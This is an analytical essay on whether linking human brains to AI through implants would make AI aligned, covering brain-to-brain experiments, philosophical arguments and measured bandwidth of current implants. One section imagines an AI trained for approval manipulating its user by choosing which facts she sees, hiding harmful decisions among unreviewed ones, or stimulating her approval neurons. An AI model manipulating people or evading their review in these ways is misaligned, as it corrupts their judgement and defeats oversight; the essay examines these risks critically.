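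A more recent and highly speculative idea would use few electrodes. Engineers would train an artificial neural network to predict what a person's neurons will do next, then use the electrodes to write the predictions back into the brain. The brain would learn to use the network as the network learned to predict the brain, which might let them make good use of a narrow connection. The network could also be faster than neurons, which can take tens of milliseconds to pass on a signal. As its predictions improved, more and more of the person's thinking would run on the computer, until perhaps all of it did.

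Collecting the training data could take years. If a thousand electrodes each record ten times a second whether nearby neurons are firing, they produce 10,000 bits per second. The filtered web text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was about 570 gigabytes, or 4.6 trillion bits. The implant would have to record continuously for about 14 years to collect as much. Predicting a brain may take less data than predicting text, or a great deal more. A network already trained on internet text might learn faster, but it might also pull the person's thoughts towards what it had learned from that text.

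It would also be hard to tell whether the predictions were any good, because a network that writes to the brain as well as reading from it can make its own predictions come true. Suppose it predicts that Ines will approve the cable and stimulates her neurons accordingly. If she approves, the prediction was correct, whether or not she would have approved without the stimulation. Engineers could switch the stimulation off at random moments and see whether she decides differently, which should expose crude steering. After some years this test would become hard to interpret, because her brain would have come to depend on the network and switching off the stimulation would not restore the way she decided before.

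### Linked brains

People could also connect their brains to each other and use AI only to translate between them. If Ines linked her brain with that of an engineer who has laid cables, she wouldn't need to know what to ask him. Sotala and Valpola illustrate this with an economist and a physicist. A connection between their fields may be visible only to someone who knows both, and neither can tell in advance which parts of their own knowledge are worth explaining. The linked people would decide about the cable together. The arrangement would succeed if they noticed things none of them would have noticed alone, and if the translator added nothing of its own.

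How they decided would depend on how closely the link joined them. Zohny and Savulescu describe a range that starts with "connected companions", who only text and call each other often. A "harmonized pair" shares some thoughts and feelings directly, but they remain two people and can limit the exchange. The range ends with a "singular duo", two people who have become one new psychological subject. A harmonized pair could disagree about the cable and would need some rule for settling the matter. That problem would not arise for a singular duo, but Zohny and Savulescu think a sudden merger could be a kind of death for the people who entered it.

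Sotala and Valpola expect that a direct connection between brains would produce something like the singular duo, if it had enough fibres. They base this on patients whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut, in whom each half of the brain can seem to have its own knowledge and preferences. When researchers asked each half of one boy's brain separately about his future, the right half chose racing driver and the left half chose draughtsman. If cutting the fibres creates a second mind, connecting two brains might merge their minds. But philosophers disagree about whether these patients have two minds, since other connections between the halves remain.

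The closest thing to a natural experiment is the case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with their heads joined. A thin band of tissue runs between their brains and connects one twin's thalamus, a relay station for most of the senses, to the other's. *A case of shared consciousness*, by the philosopher Cochrane (2020), collects observers' reports about the twins. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can describe what Krista's eyes see, and Krista can describe what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Each can feel where someone is touching her sister and can move one of her sister's limbs.

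The evidence is weaker than the twins' fame suggests. Cochrane relied mostly on documentaries and newspaper articles, because no thorough first-hand report had appeared in the scientific literature. Cochrane and Dominus (2011) disagree about basic details, such as which twin hates ketchup. Dominus's *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* describes a test done when the twins were two, in which their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes and flashed a strobe light into Tatiana's. Electrodes on Krista's scalp registered a strong response from the visual part of her brain, and the test also worked with the twins' roles reversed. The neurosurgeon did not publish the results, and some neuroscientists consider this kind of recording too imprecise to show which region responded. The twins' moods also seem to change together, but in Vancouver Magazine's *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share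 a Brain?* (2011) the neurosurgeon mentions that chemical messengers pass between them in the blood, which could be part of the reason.

If the reports are broadly right, the twins are two people who share some of their sensations. They have different personalities and sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. When Tatiana landed on her bottom in a sledging accident, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt. Cochrane argues that some of their experiences are probably single ones that belong to both girls, though the signal may instead split at the bridge and give each girl her own copy. Either way, they still have to settle what to do. Their family often reminds them to compromise, and their mother told Dominus that they seem to have a private logic for whose turn it is to decide where they go. A lifelong connection of living tissue that carries sights and touches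 has not given the Hogans a single will, though a link between the parts of the brain that make plans might have a greater effect than one between sensory relays.

Artificial links between human brains carry far less. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) linked three pairs of people playing a game in which they had to fire a cannon at rockets but not at supply planes. The sender could see the game and imagined moving his right hand when he wanted to fire. A computer detected this in his EEG and sent a command across the campus, triggering a magnetic pulse to the receiver's motor cortex that made his hand jerk and press a touchpad. The signal took about 650 milliseconds from end to end. For safety, the experimenters left at least 20 seconds between pulses, and since each pulse could convey at most one bit, the link could carry no more than 0.05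 bits per second. The receiver couldn't see the game, so only the sender decided when to fire.

In later experiments the receiver had something to decide. Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015), in *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, had one person work out what another was thinking of from answers that arrived as stimulation of the visual cortex. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, linked people in threes. Two senders could see where a falling block had to fit, as in Tetris, but the receiver could not. Each sender voted by looking at one of two lights, which flashed 17 times a second for turning the block and 15 times a second for not turning it. A computer identified the light from the sender's EEG. The receiver got a yes as a magnetic pulse strong enough to make them see a flash, and a no as a pulse too weak to do so. The receiver then chose by looking at one of the lights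 in the same way, and the senders had one chance to correct a mistake.

Five groups played 16 rounds each and placed 81.25% of the blocks correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The experimenters falsified one sender's votes in 10 of the 16 rounds, and the receivers gradually learned to trust the other sender. Jiang and colleagues calculated mutual information, which is how much one person's choice reveals about another's and is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no choice. It was 0.336 bits between the receiver and the reliable sender, and 0.051 for the unreliable one, which is hardly more than the error they would expect from so few rounds. The computer took ten seconds to read each vote, so the reliable sender conveyed about 0.03 bits per second at best, less than a push-button and a lamp could convey. The experiment shows that people can combine votes delivered to their brains,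 but all the reasoning about where the block should go happened separately in each sender's head.

Implanted electrodes have allowed experimenters to do more with animals. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, a review, describes an experiment in which activity recorded from the hippocampus of trained rats improved untrained rats' performance on a memory task, which the review classes as a transfer of memory or acquired knowledge. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* reports that monkeys have shared control of a virtual arm. In one version, the computer added two monkeys' signals together, which cancelled some of the noise. In another, one monkey steered the arm from side to side and the other up and down, and each made fewer errors. Jiang and colleagues also mention linked rats whose brains jointly solved a weather-forecasting problem, although the rats did not know they were forecasting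 or working together. If linked people approved the cable in that way, the decision would come from human brains, but nobody would have understood it.

Human groups would presumably want to share more than votes, and they would then depend heavily on the translator. Turning an engineer's knowledge of the seabed into activity that Ines's brain can use would take a far more elaborate system than comparing two flashing lights does, very likely a large neural network that neither of them could inspect. They could check its output by talking to each other, but only if they suspected a mistake. The man with the speech implant knew at once that he had said nothing about killer whales, but Ines would have no similar way to tell if her new confidence in the cable had come from the translator rather than the engineer.

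## Does a person joined to an AI have human values by definition?

Ines seems to have a problem if her new confidence in the cable might have come from the translator. Some advocates of merging would reply that she doesn't, because whatever has become part of her thinking is hers. ccnation, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that once an AI has become part of its user, "of course it will be aligned with you—it is you!"

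A more careful version of the by-definition argument starts from the premise that a person who gains a new part, such as an artificial hip or a hearing implant, is still a person. A human joined to an AI is therefore a human with more parts. Whatever a human wants after thinking it over, rather than on a passing impulse, is a human value, because human values have no other source. An AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what people want. The joined system is a person pursuing what that person wants, so by definition it cannot be misaligned.

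If merging worked, it would remove the two problems that make alignment hard. The person would supply her own goals, so nobody would have to specify the right one, and there would be no separate machine to oversee.

"Human value" has two meanings. It can mean anything that some human wants, in which case a poisoner's wish to poison his neighbours is a human value. It can also mean the things people generally care about and hope a powerful AI would protect, such as their lives and their freedom to live as they choose. The argument shows at most that a joined system has human values in the first sense, but to feel safe, people need it to have them in the second.

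The argument still has some merit. Few people want to poison anyone, and a stranger picked at random is probably safer than a powerful machine with randomly chosen goals. A joined system that closely resembled an ordinary person would therefore be reassuring. But whether it would resemble one depends on facts about the brain, the AI and the link between them, so it can't be settled by definition.

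### The AI as a layer of the self

The fullest defence of the idea is Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, a 2017 essay of some 38,000 words that Tim Urban wrote after talking to Musk. Urban observes that technology has always belonged to the people who made it. Cars do people's walking and computers do their remembering, and extensions of the people "by definition belong to the people". But he doubts that this holds for a separate AI, because something that thinks better than any human might not be content to serve as an extension, even if people built it to be one. Musk's answer, as Urban reports it, is that people must be the AI instead of owning it.

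Urban explains how this could be possible by comparing an implant to the rest of the brain. People experience the activity in their limbic system and cortex, such as hunger or a train of thought, rather than the tissue itself, and they call all of it "I". Similarly, a person with an implant would experience the information flowing through the electrodes rather than the electrodes themselves, and Musk expects that information to feel as much like her as her hunger does. He thinks this requires a link fast enough for the AI to relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. With a slower link, the AI would remain something "other" and be more likely to turn on people.

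One night the idea made sense to Urban, and he felt that the AI would fully be him. The next day he tried to explain this to a friend and confused them both. He says it has made sense to him only some of the time since, much like the idea that time is relative.

Even if the intuition were steady, it would only be about how the arrangement feels, and a hunch that feels like Ines's own may still have come from the AI. People misjudge the source of their ideas even without implants. In 1976 a US judge found that George Harrison, who presumably felt that the melody of "My Sweet Lord" was his own, had subconsciously copied it from an earlier song.

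The comparison with the limbic system is meant to give a reason to trust the new layer. The cortex is more intelligent than the limbic system and still spends much of its time satisfying the limbic system's desires for food and company. But the two grow from the same genes, learn from the same rewards and die together, so neither could gain by getting rid of the other. An AI is trained on some other objective, runs in a data centre and would keep running after its user died. niplav calls the comparison leaky because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with different goals, where an optimizer is anything that searches for ways to achieve a goal. The brain therefore offers no precedent for living safely with a more intelligent part that has its own aims.

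Besides, the cortex does not serve older drives especially faithfully. People drink diet cola to get sweetness without the calories, use contraception to have sex without children, and take a pill to quieten fear when it gets in the way of a flight. An AI that treated human wishes in the same way might give people something that felt like friendship or achievement but was neither. *We have to Upgrade*, a LessWrong post that favours merging, expresses the hope that people could become something like "the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small cluster of cells that helps to produce fear, which people sometimes take pills to suppress.

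A smarter partner that sincerely wanted to help would still face a difficulty that the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates with ants. He supposes that ants had somehow been able to align humans with their interests, and he writes imagined memoirs of humans aligned in various ways. None of the arrangements seems completely satisfactory, because the humans have options that the ants could never have imagined and that ant concepts barely fit. An option of this kind would be to move a colony into a sealed tank with endless sugar. Nothing in an ant's head determines whether it would want that. Similarly, a person's wishes might not determine what the AI half of a joined system should do with options that she can't conceive of.

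A defender of merging would say that she could conceive of them, because the AI's concepts would now be hers too. That is a good reply if the AI is part of her, so it matters what makes something part of a person.

### Whether the whole is a human

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that a device can be part of someone's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that Otto believes a museum is on a certain street even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what biological memory does for other people.

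Clark later listed conditions for a resource to count as part of a person's mind, which Erler and Müller apply to AI. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, its information must be easy to access, and the user must accept that information more or less automatically. Their example is Theodore, who carries a moral adviser on his phone and always takes its advice without hesitation. If Clark is right, Theodore himself is reasoning about ethics whenever the adviser is. Erler and Müller consider the thesis too controversial to rely on, but anyone who accepts it for a phone should accept it for an implant. Urban and the technologist Ramez Naam discussed an interface that would supply a fact the moment a person wanted it, so smoothly that she wouldn't know whether it came from the internet or her own memory.

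Suppose the extended-mind thesis is true and Ines's AI is part of her mind. The condition about automatic acceptance gives reason to doubt that this makes her safe, because the less she checks the AI's advice, the more securely it counts as part of her and the less likely she is to notice when it is wrong. Erler and Müller also warn that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards the company's interests. If the maker of Ines's implant took money from the cable company and changed the software overnight, the thesis would imply that part of Ines's mind now favoured the cable. That isn't absurd, since someone who forged an entry in Otto's notebook would be tampering with his beliefs. But it means that part of a person's mind can work against her, which is easy to miss in the notebook example because a notebook has no aims.

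In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider raises a related worry, that a person might not survive merging with an AI. Many enhancement enthusiasts think of a person as a pattern, roughly the program that her brain runs, but enhancement changes the pattern. If Ines would survive small changes but not large enough ones, then at some point continued upgrades would replace her with a successor, and nobody has a convincing account of where that point lies. The successor would remember Ines's childhood and sincerely believe she was Ines, so asking her wouldn't settle whether she was. Schneider thinks theories of personal identity are too unsettled for anyone to bet their life on one, though she doesn't claim to have proved that merging is fatal.

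Strictly, the by-definition argument can survive this, because it only needs the joined system to be a human, not necessarily the same one as before. If someone equally decent replaced Ines, her pensioners would be no worse off. But it would be strange to be sure that a change drastic enough to end Ines's existence would leave a human with human values in her place.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, an opinion piece from 2026, denies that a person merged with a machine would be human at all. It argues that people who turned themselves into digital minds would be the same kind of thing as the superintelligence they feared, so humanity would still go extinct. The piece is about uploading, or transferring a mind to a computer. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that this was "the full-on-crazy version of the merge" and that he would love it, and two years later he signed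 up with a start-up called Nectome to have his brain digitised after his death. The objection is much weaker against implants, since a woman with electrodes in her cortex can still have human children. Species also isn't what matters most here. An uploaded Ines who still cared about the pensioners would be better for them than an implanted Ines who had stopped caring, even though only the second would be biologically human.

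The AI researcher Hugo de Garis makes a more damaging objection, which Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy summarise in a 2015 survey. He argues that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a joined system would be insignificant, and the resulting mind would hardly differ from a pure AI. Suppose the AI half starts out equal to the brain and doubles in power every year, while the brain doesn't change. After ten years the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total, and after twenty about a millionth. Even Kurzweil agreed that connecting brains to computers would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), the AI-risk researcher Carl Shulman estimated that the enhancements now available would add a few weeks or months. He argued that AI would improve rapidly while brains stayed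 much the same, so human-AI cyborgs would become "basically AI systems".

A small part of a system can still control the rest. The hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and thirst, weighs about four grams in a brain of roughly 1,300, yet people organize much of their day around eating and drinking. So de Garis's arithmetic doesn't show that the human part would lose control, only that its share of the thinking would be too small to keep it in control. The much larger machine part would have to be built to take direction from the human part, and building a powerful machine that does what people want is still the alignment problem.

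### Whether the values would stay human

Even if a joined system deserved to be called human, it might come to have different values. The engineer Kevin Warwick wrote about "cyborg values" in 2003, a year after he had surgeons connect electrodes to a nerve in his arm. Sotala and Yampolskiy take up the phrase in the passage quoted below niplav's essay. They think much depends on how engineers extend the brain. Gradually integrating an extension with the same basic architecture as the brain might leave someone roughly human-like, with her original values. Connecting her to programs very unlike a brain could change how her brain worked, and they suggest even smaller differences might produce values distinct from ordinary human ones.

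Much of human morality suits creatures who forget things, get tired and can't see into each other's heads, so people who lost those limits might come to value different things. People value promises partly because they can't inspect one another's intentions, and someone who could inspect them might come to see a promise as a quaint formality. niplav also warns that people whose intelligence had been greatly increased might become drunk with power, or might be unable to cope when a deeper understanding of reality overturned their picture of the world. If someone whose main aim in life is to honour the spirits of her ancestors becomes convinced that there are no spirits, it is hard to predict what she will do with that aim.

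Competition could push people further than they would choose to go. Bostrom has speculated that people might hand over one skill after another to external modules that aren't conscious, until they no longer experienced anything. People who did this could outcompete those who refused. The by-definition argument implies that nothing would have gone wrong at any stage, because each handover was a human's considered choice.

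Defenders can fairly object that a change in values need not be a loss. Plenty of people in the eighteenth century saw nothing wrong with slavery, and preserving their values exactly would have been a disaster. People also change when they have children or move abroad, and nobody says they have stopped being human. So it would be unreasonable to demand that Ines's values never change. She should want any changes to come from reasons she could recognise as good, rather than from a quirk in how a company trained its AI. But she would find it hard to tell the difference afterwards, because she would approve of her new values either way.

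Requiring a person to think things over also helps less than it seems to, because in a joined system the AI does some of the thinking. If the AI tends slightly to favour one kind of conclusion, more reflection will give that tendency more chances to influence the result.

### Three ways to get a person's approval

Suppose Ines is against the cable at first, and the AI has learned in training to get its proposals approved. It could persuade her by choosing which facts come to mind. Say there are forty true and relevant facts about the cable, twenty in favour and twenty against, and she has time to consider ten. The AI chooses the ten, she thinks carefully about them, and she decides to invest. Her decision satisfies the definition, because a human wants this after reflection. Now suppose the AI picks the ten most important facts instead, and she decides not to invest. That decision also satisfies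 the definition, so the definition can't distinguish between the two cases, even though the pensioners are much safer in the second.

The AI could also leave her opinions alone but ask for them very rarely. Suppose the joined system makes a million decisions a day and Ines approves one. She couldn't approve them all, because at ten seconds each, one day's decisions would take her almost four months without sleep. If the whole system is a human being, then all million decisions are a human's decisions, and the system still meets the definition. But whether the pensioners are protected depends on the 999,999 decisions she didn't see. If a hundred of the million are harmful and she examines one at random each day, she will find a harmful one about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years. If the AI chooses which decision she sees, she may never find one.

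A defender might answer that people don't approve most of what their own brains do. Nobody decides which muscles to tighten when they stumble, or picks every word before they say it. This is true, so rare approval isn't a problem in itself. People can safely leave these things to the rest of the brain because it has a long record of doing them in ways that suit the person. An AI could earn similar trust with a similar record, or Ines could use her one decision a day to set a policy that the AI then followed. In both cases she is safe because the AI reliably does what she wants when she isn't checking, which an AI used through a keyboard would also have to do.

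Finally, the AI could stimulate the neurons that produce her feeling of approval, so that the cable feels right to her when she considers it. Wait But Why describes a similar danger, in which a hacker who could put information into someone's brain might change that person's vote, or make them want to do something terrible, without their ever knowing. Medical brain stimulation has already altered some patients' moods and impulses. If a human value is whatever a human sincerely wants, the stimulated wish qualifies, since it occurs in a human brain and feels like any other wish. Yet the stimulation has protected nothing that Ines cared about, including her interest in making up her own mind.

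This last case would not require anyone to intend harm. If training rewards an AI for approval, it favours whatever method gets approval with the least time and effort. Improving the investment might take weeks and making a persuasive case might take hours, but a pulse of current to the brain takes less than a second. An AI can't deliver that pulse through a keyboard.

Defenders could tighten the definition by counting a wish as a human value only if the person would still have it after fair reflection, free of manipulation. This definition is much better, and most people would be glad to live with an AI that met it. But joining an AI to a person would not guarantee that the joined system satisfied the definition. To find out, someone would have to discover what the AI was doing to Ines's thinking and why, and connecting the AI to her doesn't make its inner workings easier to read.

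### One person's values and everyone's

Even if each joined system wanted just what its human half would have wanted, it would be aligned with only one person. Musk's hope for everybody else depends on many people joining. He told Urban that if AI is linked to the sum of a large number of human wills, the outcome will be one that many people desire, "because it would be a function of their will". He imagined billions of joined people making decisions about the future together.

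The word "function" is too weak for this purpose, because an election that gives the job to whoever came last also makes the result a function of the votes. It matters which function is used, and there may be none that deserves to be called the collective will. Suppose three people, each joined to an AI, have to decide what to do with a valley. Ana prefers a dam, then farms, then forest. Ben prefers farms, then forest, then a dam. Chloe prefers forest, then a dam, then farms. Two of the three would rather have a dam than farms, two would rather have farms than forest, and two would rather have forest than a dam. Whatever they choose, a majority would prefer something else, even if each AI represents its owner's preferences perfectly.

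Faithful AIs can also make everyone worse off. Suppose each of a hundred joined people can run a risky experiment that gives its owner 10 units of benefit and does 1 unit of harm to each of the hundred, including its owner. Each person gains 10 − 1 = 9 by running theirs, whatever the others do, so an AI that serves that person well will recommend it. If all hundred go ahead, each person ends up with 10 − 100 = −90. To avoid this, they need an enforceable agreement. Better AI might help them negotiate one, but it would also make the experiments bigger.

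Some people want terrible things. *We have to Upgrade* argues that even if people aligned AI with human will, awful people would go on doing awful things with far more power. It concludes that humans must become wiser as well as more intelligent, but it doesn't explain how an interface would make them wiser. Musk's reply to this kind of worry is that a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a catastrophe, but if everyone came from Krypton they could keep each other in check. That works for threats that the majority can stop in time. If one joined person in a million wanted to release a deadly virus, there would be 8,000 of them among eight billion. The others would have to stop every one, because a single failure could be enough. Musk's reply also assumes that nearly everybody has an interface, when the early ones are likely to go to those who can pay.

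Defenders might say that disagreement, overfishing and murder are old political problems that the interface didn't cause. That is fair, and they can claim that a world of faithful joined systems would be as well aligned with humanity as humanity is with itself. But most people hope for much more than this from aligned AI, and they may need more once each person commands enormous power.

### Whether a safe link would be a pointless one

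In a comment that the same reader quoted to niplav along with the survey, Shulman objected to the whole proposal, writing that creating aligned AGI through brain-computer interfaces "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". It would be reckless for people to connect their brains to an AI that wasn't already aligned. Shulman remarks that letting an advanced AI read and write to human brains doesn't seem like something to do with an AI you don't trust. But if people already had an aligned AI, they would have solved the problem without the link. An AI that was trying to help would understand what people told it in ordinary speech, and it could develop the technology for merging later if they still wanted that for its own sake.

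The dilemma is a strong objection to the most dramatic version of merging, in which people connect themselves to a finished superintelligence to make it safe. The link would not change the AI's aims, which were fixed in training, and it would give the AI access to its users' brains. Advocates could still defend the link as useful for another purpose, such as quicker conversation or protection against a dictator, but they would then be giving up the claim that joining a person to an AI makes the AI aligned.

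Supporters of merging have a better reply, which is that an AI may be neither trustworthy nor dangerous when it is first connected. Some software is safe because it is too weak to do much harm. A spelling checker has no hidden goals, and an implant that only helped someone hold eleven things in mind instead of seven probably wouldn't either. Engineers could therefore start with a human being and extend her mind a little at a time. Each addition would be small compared with what was already there, and it would spend months learning from her brain before anyone enlarged it. She and other people would check that she was still herself before they added the next. A superhuman mind would exist only at the end of the process, and it would have grown out of a human one. At no stage would anyone have had to trust a powerful AI they didn't know, and the link would still have a purpose, because the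 final mind would get its values through it.

This is the best reply to Shulman, and it fits Sotala and Yampolskiy's view that a gradually integrated, brain-like extension could in principle preserve someone's values. But it depends on several assumptions that nobody has yet shown to be true.

The additions would have to acquire the person's values instead of some substitute. An extension that had learned to predict Ines's neurons would predict her well as she is today, but might behave quite differently in situations she has never faced. Perhaps it would be enough for the extension to add memory and imagination while her wants still came from her own brain. This is attractive because she would become more capable without acquiring a second set of aims. The arrangement would have to hold even when the extension did most of the planning, since most errors would then be likely to arise in the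 plans.

The checks would also have to stay reliable even as the person doing them changed. If one upgrade slightly damages Ines's judgement, she will use that damaged judgement to assess the next. Suppose each upgrade has a 1% chance of corrupting her values without anyone noticing. Her chance of getting through a hundred upgrades with her values intact is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the risk per upgrade is 0.1%, that chance rises to about 90%. Engineers could improve the odds by comparing her with volunteers who had stopped at earlier stages, or by making upgrades reversible. Both precautions would become less effective over time, because the volunteers would gradually lose the ability to understand her and her brain would come to rely on the upgrades.

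Small steps can also add up to a large change. A strip of paper can shade from red to yellow so gradually that no two neighbouring patches look different. De Garis's objection applies to the far end of the process, where almost all of the thinking happens outside the brain, however gradual the steps were. To answer it, engineers would need evidence that the values had spread into the new parts, or that the old parts still made the final decisions. They would also have to finish while the result still mattered. Moravec thought that a human mind could stay competitive with AI in a digital world only by becoming something very different from a human. If he was right, anyone who insisted on staying recognisably human would fall behind.

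Researchers could attempt much the same series of upgrades without modifying a brain, by using a weak AI that they trust to help check a slightly stronger one, then repeating the process with stronger AIs. Starting with a human has one real advantage, which is that Ines already has human values, while a machine has at best an imitation of them. A serious drawback is that researchers would have to get her upgrades right with far less practice. They can train a network a thousand times, test each version in conditions designed to make it misbehave, and delete the ones that do, but they could not ethically treat Ines that way.

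## How much information can pass between a brain and a machine

The best defence of merging requires extending Ines's mind a little at a time, which would take a connection that carries far more information than speech or typing. Musk assumes that enough electrodes will provide one. Implants already record a great deal, but only a tiny part of it becomes anything the user meant to convey, and there is some evidence that people don't have much more to send.

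### Counting bits

A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, such as heads and tails. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can narrow eight down to one. In general, a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. A predictable choice carries less, so an n after the letters "questio" gives an English reader almost no information. A person's information rate is the number of bits they communicate per second, after subtracting for errors.

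To measure it for a cursor, researchers show the user a grid of squares and highlight one at random. The user moves the cursor there and selects it, and then another square lights up. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, scored their volunteers with this formula:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t

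B is the rate in bits per second, N is the number of squares, C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and t is the time in seconds. If W is larger than C, the rate is zero. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard with a backspace key, so one of the N keys produces no text and every mistake takes an extra correct selection to undo. Suppose someone using a grid of 36 squares makes 50 correct selections and 5 wrong ones in a minute. Each selection counts for log₂ 35, or about 5.13 bits, so the rate is 5.13 × (50 − 5) / 60 ≈ 3.8 bits per second.

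The score also depends on the grid. Card and colleagues had the man with the speech implant select squares with a cursor he moved by imagining hand movements and with an eye tracker. On a grid of 196 small squares, he scored 2.90 bits per second with the cursor and 0.80 with the eye tracker. On a grid of 36 large squares, he scored 1.67 with the cursor and 2.59 with the eye tracker. Some versions of the task also cap the score. *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* describes a version in which a monkey had to hold the cursor on a square for 450 milliseconds, and the first 200 milliseconds after each selection didn't count. With 36 squares, a monkey with perfect control could not have scored more than 5.13 / 0.65 ≈ 7.9 bits per second, however many electrodes it had.

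### Whether people average less than one bit per second

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Musk said that a human averages less than one bit per second over a day. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates that many tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models work with) in that time. This counts each token as one bit, which is too low. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses a classic estimate that ordinary English carries about one bit per character. A token averages roughly four characters, so Musk's reasoning shows only that people average less than about four bits per second.

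His conclusion may still be right. At one bit per character and five characters per word, a person has to produce 86,400 / 5 = 17,280 words a day to average one bit per second. That takes 108 minutes of talking at 160 words a minute, a comfortable pace for a lecture. A teacher might well talk more than that in a day, though a quiet person would talk far less. The man in Card and colleagues' study produced 1,960,163 words on the 444 days he used his implant, which is about 4,400 words a day, or 0.26 bits per second.

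But a daily average is a poor guide to how much a faster link would help, because it includes the hours when people are asleep, listening, or have nothing to say. The man with ALS spoke at an average of 56 words per minute. At that speed, all his words took about 583 hours, roughly 15% of the 3,800 hours he had the system running. He spent some of the remaining time moving the cursor, but he could have been talking for much of it. If a better implant doubled his speed, he would finish his sentences sooner, but his daily average would rise only if he also said more.

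### What present devices achieve

The three volunteers in Pandarinath and colleagues' study averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second on the 36-square grid. The previous best for a person with paralysis was 0.93. The fastest volunteer, a 63-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, reached 4.2 on a denser grid. About 2% of his clicks were wrong, compared with about 7% for the woman who averaged 2.2. Nine years later, Card and colleagues reported 2.90 bits per second, which is slower than the man's rate on either grid, though their electrodes were in a part of the cortex that mainly drives speech.

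Companies have announced higher figures. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reported that Noland Arbaugh, its first volunteer, scored 4.6 bits per second in his first research session. Some of the implant's threads then pulled out of his brain and his score fell to about 2, but after the company changed its software he reached 8.0. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, an article on an independent website, puts his later record at 9.51, set when only about 15% of his electrodes were working. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that by January 2026 several participants had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of people using a mouse, and that one, Nick, had passed 10 within a week.

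These numbers come from the company, and its chart for Arbaugh shows each day's peak, whereas the academic teams reported averages. The grids also differ. On the 900-square grid that Neuralink has put online, each selection is worth 9.8 bits, so 10 bits per second means about one correct selection every second. Still, the volunteers, who cannot move their hands, probably control a cursor about as well as most people with a mouse. The best mouse score at Neuralink is 17.1 bits per second, by the engineer Bliss Chapman.

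Musk is not a reliable source for these figures. He told Fridman that Arbaugh had reached "a bit per second", twice the world record. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* says it is unclear which record he meant, since all three volunteers in the 2017 study had exceeded one bit per second. He was probably thinking of the 8 bits per second in his company's announcement, which is about twice 4.2.

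Implants that produce text are not obviously faster. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two paralysed people who typed by trying to move their fingers as if at a keyboard. The faster one managed 22 words per minute with 1.6% of the words wrong, or about 1.8 bits per second, assuming five bits a word. The man with the speech implant, at 56 words per minute, conveyed about 4.7 bits per second. Another speech implant, at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words per minute in 2023 but got one word in four wrong, according to Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*.

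Such conversions depend heavily on how many bits a word is assumed to carry. Live in the Future credits the speech system in Card and colleagues' study with 14.7 bits per second, which works out at nearly 16 bits a word. A word would carry that much only if the man using the system were equally likely to say any of about 55,000 words each time, and real speech is much more predictable than that. At five bits a word, a healthy lecturer conveys about 13 bits per second, nearly three times the man's rate by the same measure.

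However, his switch to mouthing words gives Musk's view some support. His speed at home then rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, he averaged 49.7 words per minute when mouthing, with 3.5% of the words wrong, and 30.6 when vocalising, with less than 1% wrong. At least for him, the effort of making sounds had slowed communication down. Inner speech, the words people say only in their heads, might bring another gain, since it requires no movement.

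A decoder for inner speech would have to distinguish the words a person means to communicate from the rest of their inner speech. People silently read things, rehearse remarks they decide not to make, and get songs stuck in their heads. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that a decoded word becomes communication only when the user has selected or confirmed it. If the user has to approve each sentence before it is sent, the time this takes reduces the speed of the link. Without approval, the AI may receive "sell everything" when the user was only wondering what would happen if they sold everything.

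The highest figure comes from tests on animals. The implant company Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds, on its own benchmark, SONIC. Live in the Future identifies the animals as sheep. A sheep isn't trying to send a computer 200 bits per second, so the benchmark can only measure how much the device can detect about the state of the animal's brain. This is useful because a decoder can't recover an intention that the electrodes missed. But the result isn't comparable to Arbaugh's 9.51 bits per second, which counts only what he was trying to do. Paradromics cautions that performance on SONIC "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

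### Putting information in

Technology for writing information to the brain is much less advanced than technology for reading information from it. According to ElonX, Neuralink's first implant sends data only from the brain to the computer. Implants that restore touch or hearing send data the other way, but they deliver sensations that the person still has to interpret.

Musk told Fridman that a future Neuralink implant for blind people might produce something like a megapixel image from 10,000 electrodes by adjusting the electric field between them, and that later versions could surpass human eyes. This would do a great deal for someone who can't see, but much less to help a sighted person communicate with an AI, because her eyes already take in far more than she can use. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve, with its million fibres, can carry up to about 100 million bits per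 second. People read English at only 28 to 45 bits per second, and a sharper picture would not make them read much faster.

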